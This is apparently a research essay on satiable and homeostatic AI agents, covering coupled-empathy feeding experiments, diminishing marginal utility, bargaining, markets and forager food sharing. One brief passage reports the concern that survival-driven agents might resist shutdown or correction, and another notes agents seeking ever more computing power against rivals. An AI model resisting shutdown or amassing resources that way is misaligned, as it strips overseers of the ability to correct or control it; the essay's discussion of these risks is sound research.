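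The table shows how many steps both agents survived in the five-square environment, averaged over 20 training runs. The ranges cover two versions, one where the Possessor sees the raw expression and one where it sees the decoder's estimate.

| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 342 to 356 | 295 to 368 |
| Affective | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Full | 2,625 to 2,812 | 1,125 to 1,182 |

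An unfed Partner that starts at its set point would starve in about 333 steps, so in the cognitive condition it must have received almost no food. It would need at least 74 meals to survive 2,812 steps.

The ranking of the affective and full conditions is less certain because their 95% confidence intervals overlap. The interval is ±558 steps for the affective condition and ±368 steps for the better full version.

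Coupled Possessors with an untrained decoder (right-hand column) kept the Partner alive several times longer than uncoupled ones, which is odd because an untrained decoder guesses the Partner's energy at random. In the capuchin task, an untrained decoder gave no such benefit. The researchers suggest that the difference may arise because energy is continuous in the five-square environment, and they call for more experiments.

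The Possessor also loses little by giving, which may help explain the result. A random decoder's output still changes with the Partner's expression. In some runs, it may happen to indicate less need after the Partner eats, which would reward the Possessor for feeding the Partner. This faint signal has to outweigh a risk of going hungry in the capuchin task, but a fed Possessor in the five-square environment gives up only time. The confidence intervals with an untrained decoder are around ±800 steps, which is consistent with some runs having a usable signal and others not. Survival times for the individual runs would help check this.

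### Whether the result was built in

Predictably, seeing the Partner's hunger was not enough to make the Possessor share food in the capuchin task. If the Possessor's reward depends only on its own body, and eating is always best for that body, then no information about the Partner can change the best action. In training, the agents learned the behavior that this theory predicts.

Sanyal (2026) makes this point explicitly about a smaller version of the experiments in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*. Sanyal's agent simulates possible actions and picks those with the best predicted effect on its own internal state. It does not learn. The Partner's death does not end the run, so the agent has no hidden incentive to keep it alive. As before, seeing the Partner's need had no effect without coupling. The agent also stopped helping when Sanyal cut the coupling or sent an incorrect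 signal through it.

Sanyal found that, in a one-step choice, the agent switched from eating to passing at a weight of about 0.91. This is much higher than 0.1, but the agent was itself short of energy. Eating would have raised its energy from 0.55 to 0.79, while passing left it at 0.54. Its situation was closer to the case where both agents are hungry and the break-even weight is 1.

Sanyal also built a corridor in which the agent had to fetch food and carry it to the Partner. When bodies used little energy, the agent helped at every tested coupling weight from 0.25 upwards. Helping raised the Partner's final energy from 0.02 to 0.27 and lowered the agent's from 0.745 to 0.605. Under more demanding conditions, no weight up to 1 led to a rescue within the 18 steps allowed. Coupling can evidently fail when staying alive takes more energy, which is also when a partner is likely to need help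 most.

Sanyal argues that coupling differs from rewarding an agent for its partner's welfare, because the agent evaluates only its own internal state. The difference seems small, since one component of that evaluation is the combined distress of both agents, so the Partner's shortage directly lowers the score. Similarly, the reward in Yoshida and Man's experiments equals the fall in the Possessor's drive plus half the fall in the Partner's.

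Coupling effectively rewards an agent for relieving another agent's need, but this reward is better targeted than the cooperation points in Food Sharing because it stops once the partner has enough.

### Exploitation, false hunger and larger groups

The Partner in the first two experiments cannot act, so it cannot take advantage of the Possessor. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, studied agents that can take advantage of each other, though these agents are not homeostatic. They play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

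Each agent weights its partner's payoff by λ and its own by 1 − λ, so the coupling weight of 0.5 corresponds to a λ of one third. Agents that predicted their partner's moves but had a λ of zero did not cooperate, which parallels the cognitive condition. Two agents with the same λ cooperated in more than half of the rounds when λ was above about 0.40. But an agent with a λ of 0.6 kept cooperating with a purely selfish partner and scored 5 points less than that partner per round. Better predictions did not prevent this, because the agent's λ was fixed.

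The weight is also fixed in Yoshida and Man's experiments. A coupled agent would keep feeding a partner that never fed it in return, as long as the partner seemed hungry. A homeostatic partner could at least gain only a limited amount from this, while a maximizer could gain without limit.

The simulated Partner cannot fake hunger, because its expression always matches its energy automatically. If it could, even a fed Partner in the capuchin task would gain from doing so, since each extra meal removes its 10% risk. People who share according to need also face the problem of faked need. Coupling may also give the giver an incentive to avoid seeing a hungry partner, since this would lower the distress it perceives, but the simulated Possessor cannot look away.

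The decoder depends on the two agents being alike, since the Possessor reads the Partner's expression as if it were its own. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) tested a similar assumption in groups of up to 12 agents. These agents are maximizers that see the others' actions but not their rewards. Each learns to predict its own reward and uses the prediction to judge how well the others are doing.

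In Clean Up, one of their environments, apples stop growing unless an agent cleans a river, which earns it nothing. When two of the five agents valued apples twice as much as the rest, the group still cooperated, and it divided the returns more evenly than agents that had access to each other's true rewards. But no group gave more apples to the agents that valued them more. That may be tolerable when apples are a bonus, but among homeostatic agents the same error could give an agent that needs six units of food the same ration as one that needs three.

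Mohamed and colleagues also show that an agent can end up with nothing even when agents are rewarded for the others' average outcome. Their closest equivalent to coupling adds this average to each agent's own reward. With access to true rewards, these agents produced the most apples in Clean Up, 1,530 per episode, but the poorest agent got none and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Agents with a penalty for inequality produced about 12% fewer apples, but each took roughly a fifth of them and did a fifth of the work.

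Coupled homeostatic agents might divide food more evenly than the first group, because squared error gives extra weight to the hungriest agent. The experiments with a Possessor and a Partner cannot test this because they involve only two agents.

### The case for vulnerable robots

Before these experiments, Man co-authored a 2023 proposal, led by the neuroscientist Leonardo Christov-Moore, to give machines affective empathy. They argued that work on artificial empathy concentrates on recognizing emotions and acting out suitable responses, and that a machine that does only this resembles a sociopath, who understands other people's pain without caring about it. They proposed artificial agents that can be harmed and that also feel the harm of others.

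The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, another co-author, had outlined the first half of this idea with Man in 2019, proposing an AI that would treat certain internal variables as its own health and try to keep them in balance. Crable reports in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* that Damasio has since received a US patent for the idea, although such systems may still be some way off.

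Every agent in the experiments was vulnerable, but only those that also shared the Partner's drive learned to help, which supports the second half of the proposal better than the first. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, nevertheless argue that vulnerability can lead to care, because an agent that can die has reason to keep its future options open, and other agents can widen or narrow those options. Keeping others healthy may therefore benefit the agent over a long enough period, and it may come to treat reliable partners as part of itself.

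They cite the experiments with the Possessor and the Partner as support, but the researchers in those experiments added the coupling by hand. Vulnerable agents without the coupling let their partners starve. The argument might still hold for agents that plan much further ahead, since the short-sighted agents in the field were a poor test of it.

Christov-Moore and colleagues also cite a simulated agent that gave up some of its freedom of movement so that a pet could move more, although its designers had not given it an explicit goal of helping. However, the agent did this when its representation included the pet's states as well as its own, which looks like another form of coupling.

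They acknowledge that an agent with a drive to stay alive might resist being shut down or corrected. Coupling could make this worse, because the survival of the others it feeds would give the agent another reason to keep running.

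## Diminishing marginal utility as an argument for sharing, and its limits

In the feeding experiments, agents helped a partner only after a designer had made the partner's hunger part of the agents' own drive. An older argument for sharing, from economics, doesn't require drives or set points. If each additional unit of a good is worth less to whoever holds it, a unit benefits someone who has few more than someone who has many. Pihlakas applies the same principle to the benchmark goals that have no natural limit.

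### Averages over extremes

Pihlakas describes an agent that balances gold and silver coins using two concepts from economics: a concave utility function and convex indifference curves.

An indifference curve joins all the combinations of two goods that an agent likes equally. Suppose an agent's utility is √gold + √silver. Five coins of each kind give it a utility of 4.47. With one gold coin it needs about 12 silver coins to be just as well off, and with no gold it needs 20. On a graph with gold on one axis and silver on the other, these points form a convex curve, meaning one that bows towards the corner where the agent has nothing. The agent prefers a mixture of two combinations on the curve to either one. Twenty coins of either kind alone give it 4.47, but ten of each give it 6.32. Pihlakas cites consumer research for the view that people generally prefer such averages to extremes.

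If an agent's utility is the sum of its coins, its indifference curves are straight lines and the mix does not matter. Goods such as left and right shoes are at the other extreme, because a second right shoe is nearly useless without a second left one. Pihlakas mentions shoes as a possible extension but has not built an environment for such goods.

The two descriptions are not quite equivalent, because an agent can prefer variety without valuing a good any less as it gets more of it. An agent whose score is gold multiplied by silver also prefers five coins of each (25 points) to nine of one and one of the other (9 points). But while it holds five silver coins, each extra gold coin adds exactly five points, however much gold it has. A preference for variety is enough to make trade worthwhile, but the argument for equal shares requires diminishing marginal utility.

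The example so far has only one agent, which divides its effort among several goods. Pihlakas also expects diminishing returns to make agents less greedy towards each other. That does not follow from an agent keeping its gold and silver coins in balance, because it could do so and still take all of both.

### Dividing ten units

Suppose a planner has ten units of food to divide between two agents, each with a utility of √food, and wants to maximize their total utility.

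| Split | First agent's utility | Second agent's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 3.16 | 0 | 3.16 |
| 9 and 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 7 and 3 | 2.65 | 1.73 | 4.38 |
| 6 and 4 | 2.45 | 2.00 | 4.45 |
| 5 and 5 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 4.47 |

If the agents have seven and three units of food, moving one unit from the richer to the poorer lowers the richer agent's utility by 0.20 and raises the poorer agent's by 0.27. With identical curves, some transfer like this would raise the total from any uneven split. The total is highest when a little more food would be worth the same to both agents, which in this case happens when they have equal amounts. If every unit were worth the same to both agents, however much they already had, all splits would have the same total and the planner would have no reason to prefer any of them.

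In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou applied this reasoning to income. He argued that a transfer from a rich person to a poor one "of similar temperament" raises total satisfaction because it satisfies more intense wants at the expense of less intense ones. The argument requires that the transfer not shrink the total amount available. If agents gather less food because they have to share it, and the ten units fall to eight, equal shares give each agent four units and their total utility is 4.00, the same as when ten units are split nine to one.

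Pigou also considered the objection that rich people may get more satisfaction from the same income. He thought these differences came largely from upbringing and habit, and would fade once poorer people had lived with higher incomes for long enough.

The economist Abba Lerner devised an argument for equal shares that applies even if the differences are permanent. His proof concerns a planner who does not know which person benefits most. Meade (1945), in *Mr. Lerner on "The Economics of Control"*, singled it out as an elegant addition to a familiar argument.

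Suppose one of the two agents gets twice as much utility from any amount of food, so its curve is 2√food. A planner who knew which agent this was would give it eight units and the other agent two, for a total utility of 7.07. Equal shares would total 6.71 whichever agent it was. A planner who had to guess would get 7.07 half the time and 5.66 the other half, for an average of 6.36. Because both curves flatten, a wrong guess loses more than a right guess gains, compared with equal shares.

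The proof assumes that unknown odds are even, which critics have disputed since the 1950s. *Uncertainty, Equality, Fraternity* (Stewart, 2021) recounts the economist Ian Little's objection that only ignorance can follow from complete ignorance. Amartya Sen and others answered with a version that uses no probabilities. In that version, equal shares have the best worst case, as they do here (6.71 against 5.66). But a planner who looks only at the worst case will turn down enormous likely gains to avoid a tiny possible loss.

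Stewart takes a middle position in which the planner considers every possible set of odds. Equal shares are then acceptable under a fairly wide range of decision rules, though some of those rules also permit very unequal divisions. Ignorance is therefore a reason to consider equal shares, but whether it rules out other divisions depends on the decision rule.

### Gains from trade

Diminishing marginal utility can also lead agents to trade without a planner. Suppose two agents each have a utility of √food + √water. One has ten units of food and the other has ten units of water, so each has a utility of 3.16. If they trade five units of food for five of water, each agent's utility rises to 4.47. Neither has to care about the other, because each gains more from the units it receives than it loses from the units it gives up.

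If both agents simply added up their units, they would have ten both before and after the swap, so they would have no reason to trade.

Unlike giving, trade helps only agents that have something to offer. If one agent holds ten units of each good and the other holds nothing, the second agent has the greater need but nothing to trade. A planner would split everything equally, but two self-interested agents would make no trade.

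### Swapping food at a campfire

Garbus and Pollack (2023), in *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran an early test of whether agents could discover trade by themselves, using an environment called the Trading Game. Four agents gather food on a grid with two patches of fruit on the left and two of greens on the right, each holding five units. The agents have no action for trading, but they can drop half a unit of food on a square or pick up any food there.

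At every step, an agent eats 0.1 units of each food it carries. It earns 1 point if it eats both kinds and 0.1 if it eats only one. Half a unit of fruit lasts five steps. It raises the reward of an agent that has only greens from 0.1 to 1 on each of those steps, a gain of 4.5 points. An agent that has only fruit gets at most 0.5 points from the same half unit, because the agent still eats only one kind of food. If an agent with only fruit and an agent with only greens swap half a unit, each gains at least 4 points.

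The game alternates between 24 steps of day and 24 steps of night. A day is long enough to empty one patch, but an agent that wants both foods has to stay out after dark. At night, an agent loses up to 10 points per step when it is away from a campfire in the middle of the grid. The agents therefore tend to gather one kind of food and spend the night beside agents that may have the other.

The agents learned to return to the fire after about 10,000 rounds of training. For roughly 45,000 more rounds, they sat there eating only what they had gathered, and then they began to swap food. In four of the five runs they formed two pairs, and over three nights the group exchanged about nine units of each food, which was close to the practical maximum.

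The swaps had a built-in precaution. Two partners stood on separate squares, and each dropped half a unit of food before they changed places to collect it. Garbus and Pollack took control of individual agents and tried to cheat their partners, but every partner took back its offer in time. The pairs were less careful about outsiders, and the researchers stole food from seven of the eight pairs.

In the fifth run, two agents gathered fruit from the same patch and a third gathered greens. The third agent dropped some greens for one of the fruit gatherers, which went to collect them, and then traded with the other. When the researchers prevented this gift, the fruit gatherer that would have received it got in the way of the trade. Garbus and Pollack compare the gift to "tolerated theft", which means letting others take food that isn't worth defending. The agent gave up some greens to protect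 a more valuable trade.

Agents did not always learn to trade when trading would have benefited them. When the researchers cut the night penalty from 10 to 3, the agents stayed out late to gather both foods for themselves. They exchanged less and earned less overall. With no penalty, agents carrying different foods often met and could have swapped, but did not. A mixed diet was worth just as much in these runs, but the agents lacked a long, idle period beside the same neighbour, in which accidental gifts could turn into a habit of exchange.

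### Self-interest without a planner

The planner divides the ten units equally because it counts both agents' utility. An agent that counts only its own would take all ten, just as the square-root agents emptied the shared store. It would do so even if its marginal utility fell faster. If its utility is the natural logarithm of its food, the eleventh unit still adds 0.095 and the 101st adds 0.010.

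Still, taking things usually requires effort. If the effort of gathering each unit lowers utility by 0.1, the logarithmic agent stops at ten units, because the eleventh would add less than 0.1. An agent that gains a full point from each unit would never stop. Diminishing returns and the effort of gathering can therefore produce much the same restraint as a set point. But the stopping point depends on how much effort each unit takes. If the effort lowers utility by only 0.01 per unit, the agent stops at 100, so an agent that becomes ten times better at gathering takes ten times as much.

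Diminishing returns also make an agent with little concern for its partner more willing to share, as being full did for the Possessor. Suppose an agent controls all ten units, has square-root utility, and adds its partner's utility to its own with a weight of w. It does best by keeping 10/(1 + w²) units. With a weight of 0.5, it keeps eight and gives away two. With the same weight, an agent that values every unit equally would keep all ten.

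An agent whose utility curve flattens can also still want more without limit. For the logarithmic agent, doubling its holdings always adds 0.69 to its utility, whether from one unit to two or from one million to two million. If it can grow its holdings in proportion to their size, as an investor can, its motive to do so never weakens. Adding a second open-ended goal doesn't change this, because an agent that values both gold and silver will turn to silver when it has plenty of gold, and later back to gold.

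Some flattening utility curves do have a ceiling, though, and this is probably the best defence of diminishing returns as a substitute for satiation. If utility is 1 − e⁻ˣ, where x is the number of units held, an agent with ten units can gain at most another 0.00005, however many more it acquires. It would still prefer eleven units to ten, so it is not satiable in the strict sense, but almost any effort, risk or competing goal would be enough to stop it from taking another.

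### Comparing one agent's utility with another's

The planner's argument also assumes that it makes sense to add one agent's utility to another's. In 1932, the economist Lionel Robbins argued that comparisons of utility between people rest on value judgements and that science cannot settle them. His argument encouraged many economists to avoid such comparisons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, Robbins explained in 1981 that he considered the comparisons useful and necessary, and had only meant to clarify what kind of claim they are.

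An agent with a utility of 2√food makes the same choices as one with a utility of √food, including choices between gambles, so its behaviour can't show which function is right. Yet the function affects how much food a planner who maximises total utility would give it. If the planner is dividing ten units between this agent and another whose utility is √food, this agent would get eight units if its utility is 2√food, but only five if it is √food.

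A planner has to estimate the scale for comparing people's utilities, but the designer of AI agents can set it. Pihlakas does this in Food Sharing by scoring both agents with the same rules and averaging the results, on the grounds that their roles are symmetric. The agents in the Trading Game also share a reward function. The choice of scale is still a value judgement, but in these cases the designer is entitled to make it and can easily give the agents equal scales.

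Agents that belong to different owners have no such common authority. Each owner would benefit from declaring a larger scale, since doubling it raises the agent's share from five units to eight. A planner who could not check these declarations would not know who benefits most, as in Lerner's argument, and might do best to ignore them and divide equally. Lerner's argument helps less when one designer has written all the reward functions, because that designer knows which agent has the larger weight. If the weights differ, a planner who maximizes the sum will give less to the agent with the smaller weight.

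### When four units are no better than none

In 1987, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt attacked the link between diminishing marginal utility and equality. In his example, ten people have 40 units of a resource, and each needs five to survive. If they share equally, each person gets four units and all ten die, but an unequal division could save eight of them.

The argument for equal shares fails here because marginal utility does not fall steadily. The first four units achieve nothing and the fifth saves a life. Frankfurt also pointed to milder cases, such as the last dollar saved towards an expensive purchase, which may be worth more than all the earlier ones because it makes the purchase possible. Computing has many such thresholds. For example, a program that needs 16 gigabytes of memory may not run at all on 12.

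Frankfurt's example counts against equal shares, but not against maximizing total utility. A planner with that goal would give five units each to eight people, because that produces the most utility once the utility curve includes the survival threshold. The planner could also treat all ten people equally in another sense by choosing the eight by lot, which would give each person an 80% chance of surviving.

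Frankfurt concluded instead that as many people as possible should have enough. This seems close to the idea behind satiable agents, but Chung (2016), in *Is Harry Frankfurt's "Doctrine of Sufficiency" Sufficient?*, found a problem with it. By "enough", Frankfurt meant enough to be reasonably content, which usually takes more than bare survival. Chung supposes that ten people share 40 units, and that each needs five to survive but between six and twelve to be content. At most six people can be content, with shares of 6, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8. The other four then die, two more than necessary. Frankfurt could add a rule against needless deaths, but Chung points out that a defender of equal shares could add the same rule.

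A set point raises the same question. It may mark the level at which an agent is content or the level below which it stops working, and the squared-error reward does not distinguish between the two. Suppose ten agents each have a target of five units and the total supply is 40. Equal shares leave every agent one unit short, for a total score of −10. Feeding eight agents fully and two not at all scores −50. A planner using this formula would choose equal shares, and if the agents stopped working below five units, it would lose all ten. The designer has to specify the threshold separately, for example by adding a large penalty for each agent below five.

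### Bargaining with an agent that wants more

If there is no planner, agents may have to negotiate over a resource. The mathematician John Nash proposed a standard way to predict the result. His solution is the split that gives the largest product when the two sides' gains, each measured against having no deal, are multiplied together.

Suppose two agents are dividing one unit of a resource and get nothing if they fail to agree. Under Nash bargaining, they choose the split that maximizes the product of their utilities. If both value the resource in proportion to the amount they receive, each gets half. Now suppose the first agent's utility is its share, x, and the second agent's is √(1 − x), so only the second has diminishing marginal utility. Starting from an even split, moving a tenth of the resource to the first agent raises its utility by 20% and lowers the second agent's by only about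 11%, so the product rises. The product is largest when x is two thirds, which leaves one third for the agent with diminishing marginal utility.

In 1981, Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved the general result that an agent does worse in Nash's solution if its utility becomes more concave. *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes* (Volij and Winter, 2002) describes this as one of the results that bargaining theorists quote most often. Intuitively, an agent that gets most of the benefit from a small share has a lot to lose if talks break down and little to gain by holding out for more.

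The same calculation applies to agents with a limited need. The table shows what different agents would get when they bargain with a maximizer over ten units of food. The maximizer gains one point per unit, and neither side gets anything without a deal.

| Agent bargaining with the maximizer | Its gain from y units | Units it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Another maximizer | y | 5 |
| Maximizer with diminishing returns | √y | 3.33 |
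| Satiable, one point per unit up to three | y, but at most 3 | 3 |
| Homeostatic, target of three | 9 − (3 − y)² | 2.43 |

The homeostatic agent does not get the three units it needs, although this would leave seven for the maximizer. It values the last half unit so little that it concedes it. The other satiable agent also wants three units, but it values each one fully until it reaches that target, and it gets all three. The homeostatic agent loses out because its utility curve flattens gradually before the target. A designer who wants satiable agents that others cannot easily exploit might therefore prefer a curve that rises steadily to the target and then goes flat.

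Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, argue that concave utility doesn't reliably make an agent a weak bargainer. In Nash's solution, aversion to risks involving bad outcomes, such as a breakdown in talks, weakens an agent, while its attitude to risks among good outcomes doesn't matter. They show that for any bargainer, one can construct another that is more risk-averse about everything except the very worst outcomes and yet gets a better deal against every opponent.

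Other models weaken or reverse the result:

- Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, considered deals that might leave an agent worse off than no deal. A more risk-averse agent has to be offered better terms before it will accept such a deal.
- *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game* covers agents that take turns making offers and lose value with every delay. Here too, risk aversion can raise an agent's payoff.
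- Osborne studied a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in without knowing exactly what the other wants. An agent may gain by seeming more risk-averse than it is.

Volij and Winter question the standard result that risk aversion changes how two agents divide a sum of money even when the division involves no risk. They repeat the analysis with a theory of choice that separates dislike of risk from the value of additional money. In that theory, if both agents are risk averse, their degree of risk aversion doesn't affect Nash's split. This suggests that the weakness comes from valuing each additional unit of the resource less, as homeostatic agents also do, rather than from risk aversion.

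In the basic case, then, an agent gains by passing for a maximizer, and its owner may gain by building one. Two homeostatic agents with a target of three would have nothing to bargain over, since ten units cover both their needs. The disadvantage appears when one of them meets an agent without a limit. (A concave curve also makes an agent readier to accept a sure share instead of gambling on everything, which may make it easier to reach a deal with.)

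### Money and computing power

An agent can have modest needs and still want a lot of money. Suppose it has five needs, each with a target of three units and a squared-error penalty. It starts with none, and one coin buys one unit of anything. If it spends each coin on whichever need is furthest from its target, each of the first five coins reduces the total penalty by 5, each of the next five by 3, and each of the next five by 1. A sixteenth coin is worth nothing to it, whereas an agent with only one of these needs would want only three coins.

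If the needs return every day and coins keep their value, an agent that plans for a year ahead has a use for 5,475 coins. It has a use for more if it expects higher prices or possible theft. Computing power is similar, because it helps with almost any task and an agent can always expect another task.

Competition can remove the limit on how much an agent wants. Pigou quotes John Stuart Mill as saying that people want to be richer than others rather than simply rich. If an agent needs more computing power than its rivals have, perhaps to protect itself from them, its target rises whenever they get more.

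If an agent is not trying to outdo others, its demand for money is at least finite, since it depends on how many needs the agent has and how far ahead it plans. A designer can reduce both. Supplying food directly, or paying in something that expires, would give the agent less reason to build up reserves. With a planning horizon of one day, the agent in the example stops at 15 coins. But an agent that plans only for today has no reason to let a food supply grow back.

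### Markets where some agents have enough

Economists' best-known argument for markets is the first welfare theorem. Under this theorem, if everyone trades at competitive prices, the result is efficient, meaning that nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. The usual proof assumes that no agent is ever satiated. Every agent then spends all it has on things it values, so nothing useful goes to waste.

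Suppose one agent has ten units of bread and another has nothing. If the first is a maximizer, it keeps all ten, and this is Pareto efficient because the second agent could gain only at the first's expense. Now suppose the first agent needs only three units and is indifferent to the rest. A market may still leave it with all ten, since the second agent has nothing to trade. This outcome is inefficient because giving the other seven units to the second agent would help it without making the first worse off.

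A homeostatic agent would offer the seven units at any price, down to zero, if it counted them as too much. That works well if the other agent also has limited needs. If the other agent is a maximizer, it wants an unlimited amount of free bread, and no price balances supply and demand. One remedy in economic theory is to give the unspent income of satiated agents to those who still want something, but this again requires someone to make the transfer.

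In one variation of Garbus and Pollack's experiments, patches of one food held six units and patches of the other held four, so some agents had more of the plentiful food than they could eat. At first they gave a lot of it away, often for nothing, because they gained no more by keeping it than by dropping it. The agents with the scarcer food then began to offer some in return, and the gifts turned into trade. By the end, the agents exchanged the two foods at close to one for one, even though one was 50% more plentiful, and those with a surplus ate the leftovers themselves.

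Without the night penalty, some agents emptied two patches of the same food and dropped part of the excess, getting almost nothing in return. They had gathered more than they could eat because the game also gave them points for every new unit they picked up, however much they were already carrying.

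## Sharing from surplus among foragers and herders

In Garbus and Pollack's trading game, one agent dropped some greens for a neighbour that would otherwise have interfered with its trade. Anthropologists have debated since the 1980s whether people first shared food for a similar reason, because someone who has eaten enough has little to gain from fighting over the rest. Maasai cattle herders in Kenya and Tanzania share under rules that let partners ask each other for animals in times of need, and researchers have simulated how these rules affect herds. Both practices depend on some people having more than they need while others go short, and satiable needs ought to help most under these conditions.

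### Giving way to a hungry newcomer

The anthropologist Nicholas Blurton Jones named the idea "tolerated theft" in the 1980s. As Winterhalder (1997) explains in *Gifts given, gifts taken*, it begins with foods, such as large game, that come in packets too big for one person to eat at once. If foragers search separately, such finds are rare and come to different people on different days, so one person may be full while the others are still hungry.

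Suppose successive pieces of meat are worth 10, 6, 3 and 1 to whoever eats them. An owner who has eaten two pieces values a third at 3, while a newcomer who has eaten nothing values the same piece at 10. The owner should defend it only if the harm from doing so is less than 3, while the newcomer should accept harm of up to 10 to get it. If a fight would do 5 units of harm to each of them, the newcomer has reason to insist and the owner has reason to let go. If both can see how a fight would turn out, they need not fight or even argue.

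Jaeggi and Gurven (2018), in *Food-Sharing Models*, illustrate the difference with a collared peccary, a pig-like animal that the Ache of Paraguay hunt. On their curve, the owner of a whole carcass loses 102 kilocalories of subjective value by giving up a kilogram, and someone with no meat gains 6,172. Even an owner who is down to six kilograms loses only 1,378 by giving up another. (The weight and calories come from field data, but the steepness of the curve is an assumption.)

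The reasoning comes from the Hawk–Dove game, a model of animal contests in which a Hawk is ready to fight and a Dove backs down. If two animals are about equally strong, the one that values the food more can play Hawk and the other Dove, and both avoid a fight. But a convention that favours owners can also prevent fights. Owners may play Hawk because they value what they already possess, and latecomers may respect that, as male hamadryas baboons do with each other's females. An owner that is full loses little by giving way, but whether it does so also depends on what each side expects of the other.

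In their review *Food Sharing*, Gurven and Jaeggi (2015) note that donors in this model gain nothing from the people they feed and only avoid the physical or reputational costs of hoarding. The model does not rely on goodwill, so someone who cannot impose these costs has no claim to food, however hungry they are. Gurven and Jaeggi expect little sharing where one party is much stronger than the other.

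### Dividing a carcass

Winterhalder worked out how much would change hands, in *A marginal model of tolerated theft* (1996). Transfers continue as long as the next piece is worth more to the taker than to the owner. Take a carcass of four pieces with the values above, and two people who have no other food:

| Piece that changes hands | Owner's loss | Newcomer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 10 |
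| Second | 3 | 6 |
| Third | 6 | 3 |

The newcomer gets two pieces, and the transfers stop there because the owner would fight harder for a third piece than the newcomer would. The owner has lost 4 in value and the newcomer has gained 16, which raises the total value of the meat from 20 to 32. A planner maximizing total utility would have chosen the same equal split, but here the threat of a fight produces it.

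The split is equal only because neither person had other food. If the newcomer already has one piece's worth of roots, the owner gives up one piece of meat and keeps three. If instead the owner has two pieces' worth of other food, and a fifth or sixth piece is worth nothing to anyone, the newcomer gets three of the four pieces. People rarely arrive at a carcass equally hungry, so Winterhalder expects it to be divided unequally more often than not. The total amount of food each person ends up with tends towards equality.

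With three hungry newcomers instead of one, everybody gets one piece, and the combined value rises further, to 40. The owner now loses 10 instead of 4, because it has to give up its second piece as well as its third and fourth. The model predicts that tolerated theft is most likely in small groups, perhaps because larger groups demand pieces that are worth defending.

The model also predicts that packets of intermediate size attract the most tolerated theft. The owner of a small packet still wants all of it. A very large packet causes no dispute because it holds more than two people can eat. If a giraffe carcass had nine pieces and each person could eat four, one piece would be left that neither wanted. Winterhalder points out that taking food from such a packet is not really theft, since the owner loses nothing. Only this case matches the surplus that satiable agents leave untouched, because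 in the others the owner gives up food they would rather have kept.

### Why anyone keeps hunting

If people can take a share without hunting, it is unclear why anyone would hunt. Blurton Jones ran simple simulations of this problem and found that full-time scrounging was unlikely in small groups but became more likely as groups grew. When hunters switched to scrounging, the group's average harvest fell sharply.

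In later models, some hunters usually remain because scroungers do well only when they are rare and have plenty of hunters to take from. When scroungers are common, they compete over a few carcasses and would do better to find their own food. The mixture settles where hunters and scroungers do equally well. According to Blurton Jones, good hunters also gain little by leaving, because scroungers can follow them, and an equal share of a large catch is still better than an equal share of a small one.

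A group of agents that always gave up their surplus could have the same problem. An agent that needs three units a day may prefer to take them from its neighbour's store if that requires less effort than gathering. Satiation limits how much each scrounger takes but doesn't make it gather its own.

### Tests among foragers and in the laboratory

Hillard Kaplan and Kim Hill did an early test of the theory of tolerated theft among the Ache. Over 81 days on foraging trips, they recorded almost 7,000 instances of food sharing. The Ache shared large items more widely than small ones, as the theory predicts. But they also put food aside for people who were absent, and the men best able to defend a large share did not appear to get one. Hunters received less than others, which Kaplan and Hill took as evidence against the theory.

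Winterhalder's model weakens that last objection, because it predicts unequal shares whenever people have different amounts of other food. Testing whether the objection holds would require knowing what each person had eaten before the meat was divided. Sharing with absent people is harder to explain, because they can't fight for the food. They could complain later, and a theory that includes damage to reputation can explain sharing as a way to avoid this. But the more kinds of harm the theory includes, the harder it is to find a gift that it could not explain.

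Findings elsewhere are also mixed. *Risk and Reciprocity in Meriam Food Sharing* (Bliege Bird, Bird and colleagues, 2002) found that among the Meriam, who fish and hunt turtles in the Torres Strait, the size of a harvest strongly predicted whether people shared it outside the household. Most sharing between households went one way. *Reciprocity on Demand* (Schnegg, 2015) found that exchanges among 62 households in northwestern Namibia were highly reciprocal, partly because people mostly asked their neighbours for food. This was true even though people there may demand food from anyone and usually get it, which resembles tolerated theft.

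Jaeggi and Gurven combined 25 studies of human foragers and other primates and found that tolerated theft, kinship and reciprocity had independent effects of similar size on sharing. *Authority matters* (2022) describes earlier work as favouring tolerated theft somewhat over the alternatives. However, researchers often use a recipient's need as a sign of tolerated theft, along with begging and dominance. A generous donor would also give more to people in need, so this evidence cannot easily show whether a full owner is giving in to pressure or cares about the recipient.

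Laboratory experiments can separate giving from taking. In *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange*, Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues (2018) had people forage individually, with varying luck, and then let them give resources away, try to take them from others, or resist having them taken, which meant a loss for both sides. Many participants began by taking but over time shifted to giving voluntarily and receiving in return, although the instructions had not suggested it. An earlier experiment by the same researchers, *Risk and the Evolution of Human Exchange* (2012), offered a choice between a richer but unreliable food patch and a poorer, steadier one. Sharing increased greatly among people who used the unreliable patch, while those who used the steady one hardly shared.

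Sharing may therefore start with taking, but people who meet repeatedly seem to find a better arrangement, probably because it insures them against days without food. Gurven and Jaeggi give the example of six foragers who each fail on 60% of days. Alone, each goes hungry on most days. If they pool their catches, all six fail together on only 4.7% of days (0.6⁶). Someone who gives while full can expect to receive while hungry, provided the others are still there and willing to give. A satiable agent would have this reason to share only if it looked beyond its present hunger.

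### Gifts without debt

The Maasai have an arrangement of this kind called *osotua*, their word for umbilical cord. Aktipis, de Aguiar and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperation in an Uncertain World*, reduce it to two rules:

- Ask only when in need, and only for as much as is needed.
- When asked, give if able to do so without becoming needy.

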